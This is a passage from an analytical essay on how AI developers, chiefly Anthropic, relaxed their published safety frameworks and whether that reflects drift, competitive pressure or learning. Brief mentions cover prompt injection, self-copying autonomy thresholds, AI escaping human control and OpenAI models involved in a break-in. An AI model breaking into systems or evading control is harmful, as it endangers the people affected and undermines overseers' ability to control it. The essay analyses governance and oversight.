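A changelog shows that a developer knew it was making a change, and often that it knew the change weakened a commitment. These theories don't require the developer to have been unaware of either. Other evidence is needed to show whether it tracked how far its commitments had moved in total, understood the danger, or considered how its change would combine with its rivals' changes. Proof that its leaders understood the danger and went ahead anyway would count heavily against Vaughan's explanation, but much less against Rasmussen's.

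## The case that announced relaxation is the same phenomenon

A company can announce every relaxation of its safety framework and still lose track of how far it has moved from the original, if it compares each version only with the previous one. Everyone involved knows about each step, but nobody asks whether they would have accepted all the steps at once. On this argument, announced relaxations are drift, much like the gradual lengthening of maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines, and announcing them does nothing to prevent it.

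### A moving reference standard

Suppose a company starts with a safety standard of 100 and lowers it by 10% at each revision. Its reviewers reject any cut of more than 15% from the current version.

| Revision | Standard | Cut from last version | Cut from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 10% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 65.6 | 10% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 59.0 | 10% | 41.0% |

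Every revision passes, and after five the standard is about 59. If the reviewers had compared each revision with the original, they would have rejected the second one.

More generally, if each revision cuts the standard by a fraction *d*, the total cut after *n* revisions is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. This total grows toward 100%, but the reviewers never object because they only compare *d*, the cut from the previous version, with their limit. Smaller cuts slow the growth but don't stop it. With cuts of 5%, a check against the original would fail at the fourth revision.

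Nobody in this example hides anything. The company could publish a redline each time, and the reviewers could read all of it. They would see five separate cuts of 10%. In the original units, the cuts shrink from 10 points to 6.6, so the company might seem to be growing more careful.

The example assumes that nobody compares the latest version with the first, though anyone who kept the old documents could. A large total change also need not be a mistake. Anthropic likened its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected to make mostly incremental updates as it learned more. If a first standard is stricter than necessary, a sensible organisation might well correct it in small steps, and from outside this would look the same as drift.

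Some real procedures work like these reviewers. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised to log any differences "from the prior draft", and it kept that wording in version 3.0 (2026). Each of its new Risk Reports also covers changes in safeguards since the previous report, and Anthropic says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not "significantly increase the level of risk". If it applies that test to one change at a time, many insignificant increases could add up to a significant one.

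Outsiders can fall into the same habit. Zhu points out that auditors who work only from the current text end up with a baseline that includes every unreported change. Zhu's own counts compare each version with the previous one. Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 commitments and strengthened ten. Adding these figures to those for version 3.0 would not give the total change from 1.0 to 3.0, because the same commitment can appear in both counts, and Zhu did not compare those two versions directly.

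Anthropic has some protection against a moving standard. It keeps the changelog entries for all earlier versions in the current document, although the entry for 3.0 is two sentences and a link. It also measures some capabilities against fixed dates. In version 2.0, it compared what an attacker could do with a model to what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. This way, a new model's help does not look smaller just because last year's model already gave some.

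### Two clauses in three versions

Anthropic's pause commitment and its competitor clause both changed in version 2.0 and again in version 3.0.

| Version | Pause commitment | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sept 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever safety procedures fall behind | Looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with a pause for some training | Lower safeguards possible if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
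| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Delay only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors | Competitors' behaviour built into the starting assumptions |

Under version 1.0, if a test suggested a model was nearing the next safety level and the protections for that level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model really was close, training would not resume until the protections were in place. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so it could support a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy.

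Version 2.0 changed the general duty to reducing risk in the meantime. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary substitutes, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. Anthropic still promised to pause training of any other model that was at least as capable, until ASL-3 security was ready. It dropped the promise about finances and instead said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

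This was a milder step than the change in wording suggests, because the substitutes had to give the same level of assurance as the real safeguards. Anthropic also strengthened its commitment on deleting the weights of a model that had passed the next level. In version 1.0 it would have considered deleting them, and in 2.0 it said it would do so if no substitute could make them secure enough.

In version 3.0, every commitment to pause depends on what competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors at the frontier can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case for its own. Both promises apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

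The competitor clause changed more. In version 1.0, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic said that it would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk when assessing the danger of its own, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that other models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

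A year later, Anthropic made nearly the opposite argument in a footnote to version 2.0. It said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer endangered the world by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Lowering safeguards no longer required that the other developer be a rogue state or that Anthropic need AI to avert a catastrophe. Instead of consulting governments before acting, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

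In version 3.0, Anthropic based the whole policy on this reasoning. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The phrase "race to the bottom" appears again, this time to support promises that depend on what competitors do. In less than two and a half years, an exception for emergencies had become the normal case.

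These clauses are a strong example of cumulative change but a weaker example of announced change. Anthropic's changelog listed neither 2024 step, apart from a general line about changes to its procedural commitments. Zhu counts the change to the pause commitment as silent. Anthropic described the revision as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

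Anthropic's promise to define safety levels in advance is a clearer case, because the company explained each change. In version 1.0 it promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. In version 2.1 it openly dropped the rule that it must define each level before reaching the one below, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It began applying ASL-3 safeguards that May. In version 3.0 it stopped listing specific controls for future levels, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Each reason is plausible on its own, but together the changes removed Anthropic's duty to define the next set of protections in advance.

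Version 2.0 also removed a safety margin, and Anthropic announced that too. Anthropic had originally designed its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a gap of a factor of six in effective compute, a measure of training resources that also counts improvements in methods. It dropped the fixed gap because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the gap should be. That uncertainty could equally be a reason to keep a generous gap.

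### Which steps people noticed

Some people saw commitments weakening before 2026. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, noted that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandal while other leading AI companies were cutting corners and breaking promises.

The February 2026 revision was much bigger news. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the company's original commitment alongside its account of the new policy. A video games magazine was able to check version 3.0 against the original promise, so the comparison was not difficult.

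But the press coverage largely left out the policy's intermediate changes. Semafor described the previous policy as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. That description is closer to version 1.0 than to the version Anthropic was replacing, which allowed temporary substitutes and contained the competitor footnote. Williams and Freund traced the competitor clause back to its "extreme emergency" wording, in a footnote of their own. To most readers, though, the whole change seemed to have happened in one day. They noticed the total change but missed an intermediate step, which is almost the reverse of what the argument from a moving standard predicts.

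Critics have continued to hold Anthropic to a fixed standard. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such systems could escape human control. The signatories judged Anthropic by its own warnings, regardless of what its latest policy allowed.

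### Drift and normalization in writing about AI

Security researchers have applied Vaughan's term to AI more directly than critics of safety frameworks have. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Johann Rehberger's essay of the same name, which is about companies that build products on language models. These products are open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Rehberger argues that companies know model output is unreliable but let it trigger consequential actions. Nothing usually goes wrong, so they relax their guard or stop having people check, reasoning that "it worked last time". In his account, they then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

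What Rehberger describes is very close to what happened with the O-rings, but it concerns everyday engineering practice. The companies in his essay did not publish a rule and then announce a weaker one. The essay gives some reason to think that AI companies are prone to normalization of deviance, but little evidence on whether a published revision is an instance of it.

Chris Painter directs METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he told TIME that he liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework but worried that the framework's flexibility could have a "frog-boiling" effect. That is, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

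Under the original policy, one test result could halt training, and everyone in the company would know about it. In version 3.0, Anthropic asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

In the numerical example, this would be like replacing the standard of 100 with the word "adequate". Nobody could then calculate how far the next revision had lowered it. Google DeepMind did something similar when it removed the figure of "2x" from its research threshold, as did xAI when it dropped its limit on dishonest answers. An openly announced relaxation can therefore make later drift harder to see. This argument is better than the one about forgotten totals because it holds even if everyone remembers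 the original. It is still a prediction, and Anthropic has other occasions to raise an alarm, since it issues Risk Reports every few months.

### Whether the decision makers kept the original in view

Press coverage cannot settle whether Anthropic's leaders remembered the earlier standard, because outside critics can remember a standard that insiders have forgotten. But forgetting is unlikely here because Anthropic went from version 1.0 to 3.0 of its safety policy in 29 months. By contrast, Alaska Airlines extended its lubrication interval over three decades, long enough for most of the people involved to be replaced.

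An Anthropic board member quoted by Semafor contrasted the new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song to his death. Anyone who uses this image understands that the original commitment bound the company in advance against a temptation it expected to face.

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic also compared it with a position older than the previous version. It wrote that the earlier policy had promised to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This describes version 1.0 fairly well, but it overlooks the competitor footnote that Anthropic added in 2.0. Anthropic was measuring the change from close to its original position, which made the change sound larger than the step from 2.2 was. An organisation that had lost sight of its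 starting point would be more likely to make the change sound small.

Still, there are signs that the original commitment had become unclear. In the post that Williams and Freund quote, Karnofsky called the old unilateral pause commitments "implied". Version 1.0 partly supports him, since it presents the pause as something the system of safety levels "implies". But it also contains the explicit sentence "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". Williams and Freund report a continuing debate about how strong the promise ever was. If people who know the documents well disagree about the original standard, they will also disagree about how far the company has moved from it.

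Vaughan's theory depends more on whether insiders misjudged the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly thought it was serious by the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. At the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is in substance what version 1.0 promised, except that Anthropic now chose to do it. NASA's managers, by contrast, thought the O-ring damage was acceptable and continued shuttle flights.

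But Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that a slowdown was necessary, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. So he seems not to have believed this yet when Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February. Within a year the company was pausing anyway. This looks more like Rasmussen's model, in which an organisation makes a considered trade-off without knowing how close it is to the boundary of safe operation, than like Vaughan's account of NASA, where people went on seeing the danger as normal. Public essays are imperfect evidence of what a chief executive believes, though, particularly when the company is preparing to sell shares.

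### Whether a quiet record counted as proof

At NASA, each safe return helped to justify the next flight. If Anthropic had reasoned the same way, we would expect it to argue that its models had caused no catastrophe and so needed fewer precautions. It gives other reasons in its changelogs. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to improve their quality. It excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers because it thought attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. It justified version 3.0 mainly by what competitors might do.

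The closest parallel is a change to the autonomy threshold. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help would have needed ASL-3 protections. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that triggered further study. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer believed these capabilities required ASL-3. The changelog doesn't give the evidence for this conclusion, so a reader cannot tell how much of it came from analysis and how much from a year in which nothing had gone wrong.

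Vaughan's evidence that NASA relied on past flights came from the agency's internal papers. Anthropic's published policies contain no comparable reasoning. This counts against the parallel, but not decisively, because companies choose what to publish.

Normalization could still develop through the procedures Anthropic has now adopted. Under version 3.0, the company may conclude that AI is creating high risk across the industry and go ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Like Mulloy's waivers, every such decision would need formal approval and leave a record. The first decision would probably cause serious debate inside the company, but by the sixth, approval could be routine even if Anthropic still described the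 risk as high in every report.

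## The case that it is a deliberate choice under competition

A company that calls the risk high and releases its model anyway still sees the danger, but has decided that holding back alone would be worse. On this reading, the developers knew what they were giving up when they relaxed their safety frameworks, and they said why. Their promises would have put any company that kept them alone at too great a competitive disadvantage, and they withdrew them as that disadvantage drew closer. Better information about the danger would not have led them to keep the promises.

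### The reasons they gave

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem, where everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards, the others will still produce their models, and the cautious company will lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable systems. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must show that their models are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

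Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

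Anthropic also wrote that it could have kept the old structure and defined the next two safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that loosening much harder to spot, so the company seems to have considered relaxing its commitments quietly and decided to do so openly.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it appeared. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached capabilities that Anthropic's leaders thought fairly likely within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business about as severely. He thought it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to do either alone. He also felt that the policy distorted the company's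 judgement. In a passage quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he says it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

Karnofsky's explanation differs somewhat from Kaplan's. He presents the revision mainly as a repair of design flaws, and says that neither a new estimate of the danger nor a sudden loss of hope in regulation prompted it. But his argument still depends heavily on competition, because a long pause is a much better idea if everyone else is pausing too.

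Gallagher cites two outsiders, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and they expected investors and suppliers of computing power to refuse to fund a company whose safety rules cut into returns, so their prediction didn't depend on anyone misjudging a risk.

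### How competitors entered the rules

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor's poorly protected model raises the risk to the world, subject to the conditions in its competitor clause. It reasoned that the added risk limits how much good its own safeguards can do. If OpenAI lowers them, it must share information to show that it is still more protective than the other company.

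OpenAI disclosed this outside the changelog, in the body of its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". Readers who got past the opening could find it there, and critics did, as Fortune (2025) reported the day after the framework came out.

The requirement to stay more protective prevents a race to the bottom in which developers keep citing each other's cuts to justify deeper ones. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a competitor released a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 if it judged that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A competitor with the same clause could not then cite OpenAI's 41 as a reason to go below 40, because it would have to stay more protective than OpenAI. But the clause still lets other developers lower their safeguards almost to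 the level of the least careful one.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it formally lowers its requirements because of a competitor. It doesn't specifically require this when a competitor's model only changes the group's judgement, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

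Google DeepMind's provision, added in September 2025, is based on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create. If ten developers each release a model that adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add five points, but each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small beside the 4.5 points from the other nine. Rasmussen's two people checking the same valve are in a similar position, since either could skip the check if the other could be relied on to do it.

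### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a strict safety commitment or relax it. Each pair of numbers shows how good an outcome is for A and then for B, taking profit, influence and safety together.

| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A relaxes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 4. But if A expects B to relax, A will relax too, because it gets 2 by relaxing and 0 by keeping its commitment. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each.

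Relaxing can be A's better choice even if A isn't certain that B will relax. If *p* is the probability that B keeps its commitment, A can expect a payoff of 4*p* from keeping its own and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from relaxing. Keeping is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. This condition is hard to meet with several competitors. If A had four, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its commitment, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66%, slightly less than two-thirds.

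Both developers in this game know all the payoffs in the table, including how bad the result will be. Now suppose they learn that relaxing is more dangerous than they had thought, so every outcome in which anyone relaxes becomes one point worse for both. A developer that expects the other to relax still relaxes, because it gets 1 by relaxing and −1 by keeping its commitment. The news helps only where there is already some trust, because the confidence A needs that B will keep its commitment falls from two-thirds to a half.

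In the original game, an enforceable rule with a penalty of 3 for relaxing would reduce the payoff for relaxing alone from 3 to 0, and for relaxing together from 2 to −1. Each developer would then do better by keeping the commitment, whatever the other did. Both would keep it and get 4, and neither would incur the penalty.

The first Responsible Scaling Policy looks sensible in this game. If A could bind itself and B were certain of it, B would want to hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. Anthropic hoped for something like this, which it called a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months. But if relaxing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by relaxing whatever the other does. If A binds itself now, B relaxes and gets 5, while A gets nothing. The penalty of 3 would still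 work, as long as it applied to both.

Whether a company should bind itself alone depends on what its competitors want. Karnofsky rejects even the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he means that they would rather race than have everyone hold back, no promise by Anthropic could have persuaded them to slow down.

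California's law is the closest thing American developers face to the penalty in this game, but it is much too weak to have the same effect. Gallagher points out that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. The law punishes a company for breaking its published framework, but the company can rewrite that framework. Anthropic wrote a second, less detailed document to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this left the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy legally voluntary.

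### The contrast with NASA

As NASA's engineers and managers came to treat O-ring damage as normal, they lowered their standard for what was acceptable and believed the new standard was safe.

Anthropic instead printed both standards side by side, where readers can see the gap between them. A table in version 3.0 lists dangerous capabilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it thinks the industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing the model, and controls that could stop any employee, including the chief executive, from misusing it. For itself, Anthropic promises research projects on better security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour.

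Anthropic must also report on that gap by discussing in its Risk Reports, for each threat, whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and whether it meets the industry standard. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that risk is a small share of the industry's total. NASA's procedure had no comparable category for a flight that was unacceptably dangerous but would go ahead because someone else would otherwise fly first.

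This is the best evidence that competition, rather than a fading sense of danger, drove the revision. But it comes from a policy document, and the provision was largely untested as of February. Karnofsky did not think that existing models posed a high risk or that Anthropic had yet gone ahead with a high-risk one. Anthropic could also one day weaken its recommendations for the industry, which it expects to "evolve significantly".

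The change should also make it easier for staff to describe danger accurately, and so protect against normalization. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean an expensive pause, which is the pressure Karnofsky complained about. Under the new one, the same admission brings Anthropic some embarrassment and a more demanding approval process. The difficulty is that an accurate description no longer leads to a pause. Williams and Freund similarly say that a report of unacceptable risk will not cause the reaction that a pause would have.

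### The charge of a broken promise

Many of Anthropic's critics think the company broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of later. Some said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Habryka's account and largely agrees with it.

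Those conversations were private, but one exchange was in writing. Someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment, and called the criticism lazy. After the 2026 revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, and had never claimed that they would not move. Mowshowitz read Hubinger's original comment as an attack on anyone who doubted that the policy was a strong commitment, and thought Anthropic had benefited from the impression its senior staff gave.

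The critics object that people relied on Anthropic's promise when they decided whether to support or join the company, and that withdrawing it will make the next promise, and any agreement between developers, harder to trust. Karnofsky grants that there is probably some truth in this, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. The critics do not say that Anthropic should have kept the promise at any cost. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, given the company's aims. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later, and thanks Anthropic for announcing it in advance.

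Anthropic's defenders can reply that the text had always included an exception. Williams and Freund conclude from the competitor clause that all the commitments were conditional in principle, though they also say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it. They think the company had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pause commitment and invoke the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they considered the best option.

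The reply is weaker than it looks. The exception in version 2.0 applied when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to pass such a threshold. Anthropic also said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the pause under its general right to revise the policy, not under the exception. Critics had always thought that right was the policy's real weakness.

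Both sides of this dispute treat the revision as a choice, since breaking a promise requires knowing that you are breaking it. Anthropic's Sam Bowman admitted a mistake about politics: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." Bowman meant that the prospects for policy and coordination were worse than expected.

### What separates a choice from drift

Showing that a company acted on purpose or under competitive pressure doesn't prove that the relaxations are a different phenomenon from the one Rasmussen described. In his model, managers also face competitive pressure, and they push work toward the danger boundary while trying to keep their companies in business. NASA's officials also signed their waivers deliberately, but Vaughan still concluded that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

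A better test is what would have changed the decision. People who have drifted because they misjudge the danger should stop when they learn how great it is, and a rule binding their competitors should make little difference. If competition is the cause, a common rule should change their behaviour more than learning about the danger, which should have little effect. On Vaughan's account, NASA drifted. Its managers would not have launched *Challenger* if they had understood the risk, and restraint by other countries' rocket programmes would have done little to prevent the launch.

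Karnofsky had not expected any leading developer to slow down significantly on the basis of a safety framework. Events in 2026 give a partial test of that expectation. OpenAI slowed down in August, after its evidence on Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, without an agreement that competitors would do the same. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In July, Anthropic had written in version 3.4 of its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it, and by the end of November it had delayed training too.

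In the game, a developer that expects the others to continue would not do this. New information evidently changed what these companies did, which counts against a purely competitive explanation, though it's less clear how strongly. OpenAI's training pause lasted only two weeks, its framework required some action, and a public break-in by its own models gave it other reasons to look careful. Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it's too early to tell whether the November delay will qualify.

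Around the time of the February revision, Anthropic also showed that it could keep to its limits under pressure. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut it off. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. This supports Anthropic's claim that someone else will step in when one company refuses. But Anthropic refused anyway, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

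There is no common rule, so nobody has observed what the companies would do under one. Many people inside them say they want one. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Forlini reported that in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that at the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Companies in the game above would seek this kind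 of agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to accept one.

But competition is also a convenient explanation for the companies, since it lets them blame everyone else. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He believes that the companies spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund are gentler, but think that Anthropic is doing less to win stronger regulation than it should by its own argument. Real companies can lobby to change their payoffs, which are fixed in the game.

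Competition therefore explains quite well why Anthropic would not stay committed in advance, but it explains less well how developers behave once they face a danger. It is also compatible with Rasmussen's account, because Anthropic knew what it would give up by keeping its promise but not how close its models were to causing serious harm. It could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

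The two failures call for different remedies. People who misjudge a danger need better measurements, a fixed standard to compare themselves with, and reviewers who can run their own tests. These help companies caught in a race mainly by letting each check that the others are holding back. That could be enough in the first version of the game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where developers need a rule that covers all of them, inspectors who can detect a breach, and a penalty larger than the gain from relaxing. The rule would still have to specify when a developer must stop, which requires the measurements that Anthropic found inconclusive.

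## The case that the limit is still in view

Companies caught in a race still need to know where to stop. Rasmussen's main advice was to identify the boundaries of safe work, make them visible to the people near them, and give those people a chance to learn to cope there. He recommended this because, over decades of research, he had often seen safety improvements fail when people adapted to them in ways nobody had predicted. He thought working near a known boundary could be safer than keeping a wide margin, which tends to shrink under pressure.

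An AI company that publishes a safety framework similarly writes down the level of capability at which it must act. If it later loosens that rule publicly, readers can compare the old and new limits, judge the reasons and object. NASA's shuttle programme manager didn't know about the waivers for the O-rings, but anyone can read Anthropic's changelog. On this reading, an announced relaxation is a good sign, because a company that had stopped noticing its limit probably wouldn't publish an explanation for moving it. The law now requires some explanation, but Anthropic and OpenAI published changelogs before it did.

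### Why a limit might need to move

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic pointed out when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026 that they could now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A policy written before such changes will be wrong in places, and defenders of the revisions think companies should correct it as they learn.

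In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his blog post about the rewrite, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Williams and Freund doubt that today's frameworks will remain adequate, and they are glad that Anthropic keeps changing its own.

One revision that looks like learning is to Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote it in May. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, but the model must now be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. It is hard to tell whether the new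 threshold is stricter overall, but a company that only wanted to loosen its rules would have had no reason to include less destructive weapons.

If the first frameworks were honest guesses, some rules would have turned out too strict and others too lax, and the corrections should go both ways. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments and found that about three quarters weakened or removed them. Learning alone does not explain this imbalance, though the companies may have deliberately started out strict, which would explain some of it.

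Defenders also share Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy discouraged honesty about what models could do. Williams and Freund add that it could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. They would rather a company be open about its constraints than leave in place a commitment it won't follow. If they are right, Anthropic should be more willing to declare that it has crossed a threshold now that doing so has milder consequences. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had crossed one.

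### The threshold Anthropic declared

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the document that Anthropic filed with regulators in order to sell shares:

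- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

In February, Anthropic said its newest model did not reach even the lower threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work. Under its policy then, declaring a dramatic acceleration could have committed the company to a level of security that Karnofsky thought it could not build in time. By November, that level of security was only a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic declared the acceleration based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly qualified.

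The defenders' argument predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. The models had improved a great deal since February, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about risks. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold don't include a pause, except in the scenarios that depend on competitors. Yet Eadicicco reported that less than three weeks later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it enough to get through its "most treacherous stretch" safely.

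A company that no longer had a general duty to pause slowed down after declaring that it was at the threshold. This is the strongest evidence in the record that the limit is still in view. However, reaching the threshold may not have caused the slowdown, because Amodei had already called for one in September.

### Reports, goals and redlines as feedback

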